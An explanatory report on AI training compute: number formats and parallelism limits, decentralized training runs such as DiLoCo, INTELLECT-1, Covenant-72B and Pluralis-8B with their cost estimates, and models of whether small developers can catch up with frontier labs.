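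Even when a number format doubles a chip's peak speed, the gain in practice can be much smaller. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested both chips on inference with Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. On eight B200s, 8-bit arithmetic was only 34–36% faster than the 16-bit format FP16, despite having twice the peak speed. Another 16-bit format, BF16, was the fastest, at about 11,000 tokens a second. FP16 and BF16 have the same peak speed and performed equally well on a single GPU. The study concludes that the software handled FP16 less efficiently when it split the work across several GPUs. These results are for inference, so they don't show how much 8-bit arithmetic would speed up training.

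Server design also affects performance. With a smaller Llama model, B200s in a Lenovo server produced 16% more text than B300s. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* warns that a buyer who tested only that server would have blamed the chip for a difference caused by the server's design. The more of its permitted power a B300 drew, the better it compared with the B200.

Dally remains optimistic about future chips, but in 2024 he expected only about another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better number formats, sparsity and data movement, compared with a 1,250-fold gain over the previous 12 years. If performance per purchase dollar rose at the same rate as efficiency, a tenfold gain would sustain the recent 49% yearly growth for less than six years.

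## Experiments in spreading one training run over many chips

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which had to combine their results at every step before any could start the next. A developer who can pay for enough chips therefore also needs a fast network between them and software that can handle chip failures.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, compares network speeds. Chips inside one machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. The rate drops to tens of gigabytes between machines in a data centre, and to tens of megabytes over the internet. A thousand GPUs scattered across the internet have the same peak computing speed as a thousand in one building, but with ordinary training software the scattered ones would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

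Failures are common too. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Because the chips work in lockstep, one failure stops all of them until the run restarts from its last saved copy.

### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips use a batch of tokens to calculate the gradients, or how the error depends on each parameter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide this work:

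| Method | What each chip or group of chips handles | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Gradients for every parameter | Once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each layer's matrices | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of its last layer, and gradients on the way back | Each time data passes to another group |
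| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's data, to and from the chosen experts | In every layer with experts |

In data parallelism, each copy of the model receives about two numbers per parameter at every training step. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 32 gigabytes. The transfer takes 0.64 seconds at 50 gigabytes a second, but 21 minutes over an internet connection of 200 megabits a second.

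Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges, so developers use it only over very fast connections such as Nvidia's NVLink, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but can leave chips idle, since the second group of layers has nothing to do until the first has finished. Developers therefore cut the batch into m pieces and feed them through one after another. With P groups of layers, the share of time lost is

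(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m).

With eight groups of chips, each chip is idle 87.5% of the time if the batch is not divided. Splitting the batch into 32 pieces cuts the idle time to 18%. Newer schedules can fill the remaining idle time by postponing calculations that no other group is waiting for, but they need more memory.

Large runs combine several methods. Each method's traffic grows with the number of parts it creates, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers, so using a little of each method causes less traffic than using a lot of one. The training run for Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, used 64 copies of the model, split each copy into 8 groups of layers, and divided every layer among 8 chips (tensor parallelism), for a total of 4,096 GPUs. The best combination depends on the connections between chips. DeepSeek used no tensor parallelism for V3, partly because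 its GPUs had slower connections within each machine.

### Why extra chips bring less and less

Even with a perfect network, some of the work has to happen in sequence. If a share s of a job can't run in parallel, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from n chips as

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 1% of the work is sequential, a thousand chips finish the job 91 times as fast as one chip, and ten thousand finish it 99 times as fast. No number of chips can finish it more than 100 times as fast.

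In training, the layers have to run in order, and each step has to wait for the one before. A developer can take fewer steps and use more data-parallel chips by processing more tokens per step, but only up to a point. Gradients from a small batch are noisy, and more tokens make them more accurate. Once they are accurate enough, further tokens barely improve the update.

Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2018, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use in their analysis. The improvement from one step with a batch of b tokens is

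ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_noise/b),

where ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch. The noise scale, b_noise, is also the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring rapidly diminishing returns. If b_noise stays constant, the number of steps needed is proportional to 1 + b_noise/b, and the number of tokens, and so the training compute, to 1 + b/b_noise.

For a noise scale of 4 million tokens, this gives:

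| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Training compute, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 5× | 1.25× |
| 4 million tokens | 2× | 2× |
| 8 million tokens | 1.5× | 3× |
| 16 million tokens | 1.25× | 5× |

A developer who starts with a batch of 4 million tokens and doubles both the batch and the number of chips finishes training 25% sooner but uses 50% more chip-hours. The formula relies on an approximation, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

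McCandlish and colleagues also found in experiments that the noise scale rises as a model's error falls, so better models can use larger batches. Researchers disagree about how fast it rises. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, or about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek researchers found growth of about 2.1-fold for the same increase, though they trained many of their models on more text than the Chinchilla results recommend.

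### The limits for the largest clusters

Testing the limits directly would take millions of GPUs, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model that searches for the fastest combination of parallelism methods. They assume a three-month run, 20 training tokens per parameter, GPUs that never fail, and eight-GPU machines joined by InfiniBand, a common data-centre network.

With H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when training runs reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The dense threshold is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than connection speed. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 40 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in late 2027.

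Larger runs are still possible beyond that point, but they waste more of the hardware. In the model, utilisation then typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs do about five times as much work.

Delay sets a hard limit on training that extra chips cannot raise. Each of the model's 100 blocks needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, a step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. About 2.2 billion such steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion parameters. By the formula 6 × N × D, training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

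The speed of each step therefore matters again at this scale, even though faster clocks have contributed little to the growth in chips' total speed. A faster clock would shorten only part of the delay, because starting a calculation and sending data between chips also take time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix multiplication on an A100 took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small the matrices. These delays are negligible in current training runs, where each multiplication takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, but Epoch AI notes that they have improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017.

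Both limits are rough. They vary with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so tripling the batch size would raise them ninefold. A study by Zhang and colleagues, published days before the analysis, found that batches can grow faster with scale than the analysis assumed. Including that finding, Epoch AI calculates that utilisation starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Connecting all the H100s at NVLink speeds would also raise the original figure, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

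The lower limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is therefore best read as applying to one kind of cluster. Developers may run out of money before they reach the physical limits, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over $1 trillion at 2024 rental prices. Neither limit matters for a small developer, because $50 million buys at most about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 500 times less than the lower limit. A small developer's problem is getting enough chips on one fast network, and several groups have tried to train models without such a network.

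### Many local updates, then one shared update

Ordinary data parallelism is far too slow over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days at 60 megabits a second, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

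DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, makes these exchanges much less frequent. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, often 100 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
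5. Every site applies the average to the shared starting copy, and the next round begins.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, with an average of 0.07, so the simplest shared update sets the parameter to 0.93. (DiLoCo's shared update also takes earlier rounds into account.)

With 500 local steps per round, the sites exchange data one five-hundredth as often. Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in model quality. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to get the same result.

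*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a much larger penalty for infrequent exchanges. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, using eight workers with slow connections. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Local steps per round | Perplexity | Time spent computing at 100 megabits a second | At 200 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
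| 100 | 18.65 | 36% | 53% |
| 500 | 22.67 | 74% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 28.17 | 85% | 92% |

With 100 local steps, the chips were idle most of the time on the slower connection. With 1,000, they were busy, but the model was far worse. This suggests that a developer can't count on 500 local steps causing little loss in model quality. The experiment doesn't refute the original DiLoCo result, though, because it used short runs and a different set-up.

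Developers can also shrink each exchange by using fewer bits per number or sending only the largest changes. They can also send the data in portions while training continues. Epoch AI estimates that a version of DiLoCo combining this last method with 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The training compute of the main runs over the internet follows from their published sizes, using 6 × N × D:

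| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | How many times larger Grok 4's was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 |

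Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 machines. The company used DiLoCo with 100 local steps between 8-bit exchanges. The machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about 8 minutes exchanging data. Based on its test results, Epoch AI considers the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from the same period with similar training compute. Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have made the model much worse.

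Covenant-72B is the largest of the four. According to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and at least 70 participants did so during the run. The organisers included at most 20 of them in each round, and 16.9 on average.

Because anyone could participate, someone could submit useless updates to collect the reward, which the organisers paid through a blockchain. The organisers' software tested a sample of the updates to see whether they improved the model. It also penalised participants whose updates improved the model more on random text than on the text assigned to them, a sign that they had copied someone else's work.

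Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. This shrank a block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a 146-fold reduction, and cut a full update for the model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants recorded the changes they had left out and added most of them to later updates.

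Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes per round and spent 70 seconds on communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each participant had to download about 17 updates, or 33 gigabytes, which would take nine minutes at that speed. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. That would mean a connection of about 4 gigabits a second, far faster than most homes have.

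Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with Llama's 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in their training data and methods. Part of Covenant-72B's success may be due to better text than Meta had in 2023, but the result still shows that a model of this size can perform well after being trained over slow connections.

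Other runs have gone less well or are harder to assess. In the same comparison, Nous Research's Consilience 40B scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for model size with a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but its training run wasn't necessarily larger than Covenant-72B's.

### Training on home computers

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B still relied on data-centre chips, because every participant had to hold the whole model. Pluralis Research divided Pluralis-8B into seven groups of layers, so each participant needed to hold only one. At 16 bytes per parameter, the full model takes about 138 gigabytes of memory during training, while a seventh of it takes about 20, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

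The groups of layers had to pass data to one another constantly, so Avraham and colleagues compressed these exchanges about a hundredfold. Participants with the same layers occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters without stopping work. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer GPUs, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. In smaller tests, training tolerated tenfold differences in speed between machines, but worsened when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

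The system was partly centralised, since Pluralis ran the services that admitted machines and saved copies of the model. It was also small, processing about 170,000 tokens a second, which is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work. About 22 H100s in a data centre could do the same at 40% utilisation.

### Whether these runs saved money

The published figures suggest that training over the internet takes more computing for the same result. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens per trillion FLOP of its machines' peak capacity, 63% as many as the H100 cluster that Avraham and colleagues used for comparison. That works out to about 22% utilisation, compared with 34% for the cluster.

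The result for Covenant-72B is similar. Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but this is the share of time spent computing, not the share of peak speed. If every participant had exactly eight B200s, each participant performed 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per round, about 22% of what its chips could have done at 16-bit peak speed.

The cost of the run can be roughly estimated from these figures. At the average rate of participation, the run needed about 81 days. Around 195 B200s were running, counting those of participants whose updates the organisers didn't use, which comes to 380,000 chip-hours. At about $4 per chip-hour, roughly the rental price at the start of 2026, they would have cost $1.5 million. A single cluster at 40% utilisation would have needed 147,000 chip-hours, which would have cost about $600,000. By the same method, renting H100s for a run the size of Pluralis-8B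 would cost about $50,000 at the October 2026 price of completed rentals.

A small firm could therefore have rented an ordinary cluster to train Covenant-72B, and a university group could have done so for Pluralis-8B. Training over the internet let many owners pool their chips, so none had to pay for the whole run. Pooling could also save money if the chips would otherwise have been idle, because their owners would have paid only for electricity. No such saving is evident for the B200s, which participants could have rented out.

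0G Labs cites a cost reduction of about 95% for its approach. To save that much at Pluralis-8B's relative efficiency, a developer would have to get chips for about 3% of the normal price. That is conceivable with donated hardware, but not with rented chips.

Reinforcement learning suits slow networks better, because many machines can attempt tasks independently and send back only their results. Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines contributing. But the company trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

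### How far such training could grow

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that developers using this method are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. It found that the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the largest internet runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years.

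Recent growth has been slower than the 20-fold rate, which includes years when these projects were tiny and easy to enlarge. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. In late 2024, the largest known run of any kind was about 800 times the size of INTELLECT-1's. Grok 4's run was about 1,050 times the size of Covenant-72B's, even though Grok 4 came out eight months earlier.

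Epoch AI may also have overestimated the networks' size. It put the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of the largest data centres. At that speed, the run would have taken six days, but it took about 81.

Epoch AI looked at Folding@home and Bitcoin mining to see how large such networks might become. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A network that kept up this speed for 100 days could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 40 times as large as Covenant-72B's but 4% of Grok 4's. Bitcoin miners have about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as large as Grok 4's. Bitcoin miners earn money from their machines, so a training network would need to pay its participants comparably well to grow that large.

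Leading laboratories can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, developed a version at Google that keeps training when some machines fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. The model matched one trained in a single data centre, and its training needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

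## Mathematical models of how training ability spreads

Most advances in computing, including methods for training over slow networks, help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of how such shared advances affect which developers can train which models. In their model, the leading laboratories can stay ahead even as almost everyone becomes able to match an old result.

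### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

A developer in the model spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price-performance, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a model's error on a test text. As chips and methods improve, matching an old result takes less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also produces a better model, which they call the performance effect. On a chart of performance against spending, both effects are the same shift of the curve, measured horizontally for access and vertically for performance.

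Suppose that three developers spend $500 million, $5 million and $50,000 on each new model, and that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls tenfold every two years. A certain capability needs training that would cost $1 billion today. The first developer reaches it in about seven months, the second in 4.6 years and the third in 8.6 years. When the third developer reaches it, the first developer's $500 million pays for training that would cost $10 trillion today.

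The biggest spender stays ahead because performance rises with spending at every date. This basic version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same chips and methods, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which widens the gap. But open-weight models and paid access let others use strong models without training them.

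A ceiling on performance would let smaller developers catch up, because once the leader is close to the ceiling, cheaper training mainly helps developers further from it. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the budget can gain almost no accuracy. Some ceilings are set by what the application needs rather than by the technology. A voice-control app that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands doesn't benefit from a model that understands rarer words.

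Even then, leaders can keep other advantages. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch. In algorithmic trading or a lawsuit, where one side gains only by beating the other, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller firms to respond by specialising, as some had already done with language models for finance, coding and role-play.

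### How long a small budget has to wait

A short calculation turns the access effect into a waiting time. Suppose that a training run costs B dollars today, that hardware price-performance grows by a factor g_h each year, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g_a. After t years, matching the run's performance costs

B / (g_h × g_a)ᵗ.

A developer with a fixed budget of b dollars can afford this once the cost has fallen to b. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

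t = ln(B/b) / ln(g_h × g_a).

For Grok 4's $500 million and a budget of $5 million, ln(B/b) is ln 100, or 4.61. With hardware gains alone, at Epoch AI's figure of 1.49-fold a year for purchased chips, closing that gap would take about 11.5 years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, based on the cost of running models rather than training them. Combining that growth with the hardware gains shortens the wait to 3.1 years.

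The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. The table therefore includes a sixfold rate, as well as two cases for developers who rent their chips:

| Yearly change | Wait with $50 million | With $5 million | With $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
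| Hardware 1.49×, methods unchanged | 5.8 years | 11.5 years | 21.4 years |
| Hardware 1.49×, methods 3× | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Hardware 1.49×, methods 6× | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Flat rents, methods 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 7.8 years |
| Rents up 20% a year, methods 3× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 9.3 years |

With threefold gains in methods, hardware contributes only about a quarter of the progress, so an uneven hardware trend has a limited effect on the wait. Epoch AI found that chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that the gain in 2025 was 91%. The $5 million developer would wait 3.5 years if every year were like 2024 and 2.6 years if every year were like 2025.

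A single year of rising rents would also have a limited effect on the wait. If rents rose by 61% in the first year, equivalent to an H100 going from $1.70 to $2.74 an hour, and the 1.49-fold trend then resumed, the wait would grow from 3.1 years to about 3.7. But if rents stay flat and methods stop improving, the denominator is zero and the developer never catches up. Renting also raises the starting cost above the $500 million for Grok 4, which is an amortised cost. If cloud prices were twice that, the wait would be about half a year longer.

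Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or about 140-fold over the 3.1 years it would take the $5 million developer to match Grok 4. By then, the gap in effective compute between the developer and the newest models would have grown from 100-fold to about 4,100-fold.

### When the leader's advantage peaks

A ratio of 4,100 would matter little if extra compute barely improved the models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually be the case. They measure performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. For a language model with a well-chosen balance of size and training text, they use

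L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict every word of a text. Tenfold more compute reduces the remaining part by 30%.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, with a leader that starts at the same budget and keeps raising it. They assume that hardware price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold, and that both developers benefit equally. The leader's spending also grows 3.57-fold a year, which is the fivefold growth in training compute divided by 1.4. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The difference in loss after t years is

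gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

This gives the following values:

| Years after a level start | Leader's spending | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first the leader improves faster, so the gap widens. Later it has little left to gain, while the small developer still does. The gap peaks when both are improving at the same speed. Setting its derivative to zero gives

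t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' older value of 0.057, the formula gives about 9 years (the paper rounds this to about 10). A later experiment by some of the same researchers found an exponent of 0.093, which would put the peak at 5.6 years.

These years count from the time when the small developer's budget was enough for a frontier run. Gundlach and colleagues put that time in 2017 for a budget of $1,000. Assuming that GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020 and that costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a budget of $5 million would have been enough around early 2021. The leaders' advantage over a developer with $5 million would then have peaked in mid-2024 if the exponent is 0.155, but would keep growing until about 2030 if it is 0.057. Whether the gap is closing today in this model therefore depends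 on the exponent.

The far end of the table can't be taken literally, because the leader would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also considered a case in which spending stops growing after five years, and found that this made little difference to the gap. Convergence depends more on whether the small developer keeps making progress. Over twenty years, growth of 2.8-fold a year would make methods nearly 900 million times as efficient, and the model includes no mechanism that would produce such gains.

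It is also hard to tell how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. At the peak gap of 0.20, the observer would need about 13 tokens. After ten years this rises to 30, and after twenty to 220, roughly a long paragraph. They present this increase as evidence of convergence, but an ideal observer would still need very little text to tell the models apart.

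People who only want to run a model can catch up faster than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times as large benefits from about 100 times as much training compute, because a larger model also needs proportionally more training text. These gains continue until the user can afford to run the best model available, provided that its developer offers access.

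### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that the choice of measure can decide whether the gap closes. It describes two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct as often as possible. The second wants the agent to complete the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. The first engineer's measure, success rate, can't exceed 100%, while the second's, task length, has no upper limit.

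A simple model of errors shows how the same agents can converge for one engineer and diverge for the other. If an agent makes a mistake on each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it completes with probability q therefore has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

steps. Suppose that the small developer's error rate falls tenfold over some period and the leader's falls a hundredfold:

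| Agent | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, before | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, before | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small developer, after | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, after | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,300 steps |

The leader's advantage shrinks from 8.6 percentage points to 1 for the first engineer, but grows from ten times the length to a hundred times for the second.

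Fogelson and colleagues prove a general rule for measures that never fall as compute rises. If a measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run, because both developers approach the same value. If it has no upper limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows more slowly than log log C. (The proof for unbounded measures also requires the growth to be reasonably regular.)

The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. Suppose the two developers' effective compute after t years is C₀ × aᵗ and C₀ × bᵗ, with b larger than a. Taking the logarithm once gives ln C₀ + t × ln a and ln C₀ + t × ln b, whose ratio approaches ln b / ln a. Taking it again turns this ratio into a difference, which approaches 0.66 for yearly growth of 3.92-fold and 14-fold. The gap between the developers therefore approaches a fixed size on a measure that grows like log log C. It widens by the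 same amount every year on a measure that grows like log C, and exponentially on one that grows like a power of C.

Few useful measures without an upper limit are likely to grow slowly enough for the gap to close. The double natural logarithm of training compute rises only from 3.8 to 4.2 as compute grows from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP. In several studies, strength at board games, measured by a rating that predicts the odds of winning, has grown as a power of training compute. But a chess program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a stronger one.

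Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate on a test takes about 90 times as much training compute. But even a small increase in a percentage score can prevent many failures. For a company that runs a million tasks a day, going from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability reduces the number of daily failures from 1,000 to 100.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take humans. They assume that both developers start level in March 2023 and that the leader's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, doubles every seven months. The leader's advantage in success on four-hour tasks then peaks at 47 percentage points after almost five years and falls to 8 points after ten. By then, however, the leader's time horizon is about 14,000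 hours and the small developer's is 67 hours. These are stylised estimates rather than forecasts, and a shorter doubling time would make the peak come earlier.

In the same calculation, the small developer makes about 0.55 years of frontier progress each year. After ten years, it is where the leader was after five and a half. The small developer can therefore fall further behind in time even as its test scores approach the leader's.

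Loss has a lower limit, so the gap in loss must close, but models with nearly equal loss may not be equally useful. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. If one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, a model that learns to predict those tokens perfectly, reducing their loss from 2 to 0, lowers its average loss by only 0.002. The leader can also keep winning with a negligible advantage if a contract goes to whichever model scores highest.

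### Unequal methods, data and budgets

Small developers seem to get less out of their compute, although the models assume that better methods reach everyone. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods. After allowing for this, all ten major developers still got more performance per FLOP than small developers.

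The estimated advantage ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 60-fold for Microsoft. If secret methods had made an old frontier run k times as efficient as a small developer's, the small developer would have to wait ln k / ln(g_h × g_a) years longer to match it. At yearly gains of 1.49-fold and threefold, that adds about seven months for a 2.3-fold advantage and 2.7 years for a 60-fold one.

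The larger figure probably overstates the leaders' lasting advantage. Mertens and colleagues find the biggest differences in efficiency among smaller models, while higher training compute accounts for 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier. They also count distillation from a stronger model as part of a developer's technique, although a small firm may be able to use it too. Efficiency also varied within companies. After adjusting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy would delay convergence on bounded measures, but would prevent it only if shared progress stopped altogether.

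Some methods help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but at small scales the team could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla.

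This complicates the waiting-time formula, because g_a has to measure progress beyond the methods used in the run that the small developer wants to match. Grok 4's developers already had the transformer, so its advantage over the LSTM won't make Grok 4 cheaper to match. In one example from the study, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but keeps a constant twofold advantage over a dense transformer. If much of the measured threefold growth appears only relative to older methods, the wait could be much closer to 11.5 years than to 3.1.

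The evidence for this is limited. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations. The study also covers only pre-training methods up to 2023.

**Training data.** In the convergence model, both developers train on the same kind of text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in public training text. In 2019, a widely used open collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, open collections drew on far more of the web and used trained classifiers to select useful text. It credits better data with much of the progress, but calls it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. Better data favours the leaders when it is private, but small developers can also use the open collections.

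Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the convergence model, because its data do not come from a fixed body of human text. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning drove the company's gains for 18 months. Reinforcement learning can teach a model skills that are rare or absent in human text, so the floor of 1.7 may be a poor guide to how much more the leader can gain. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model applies to such training.

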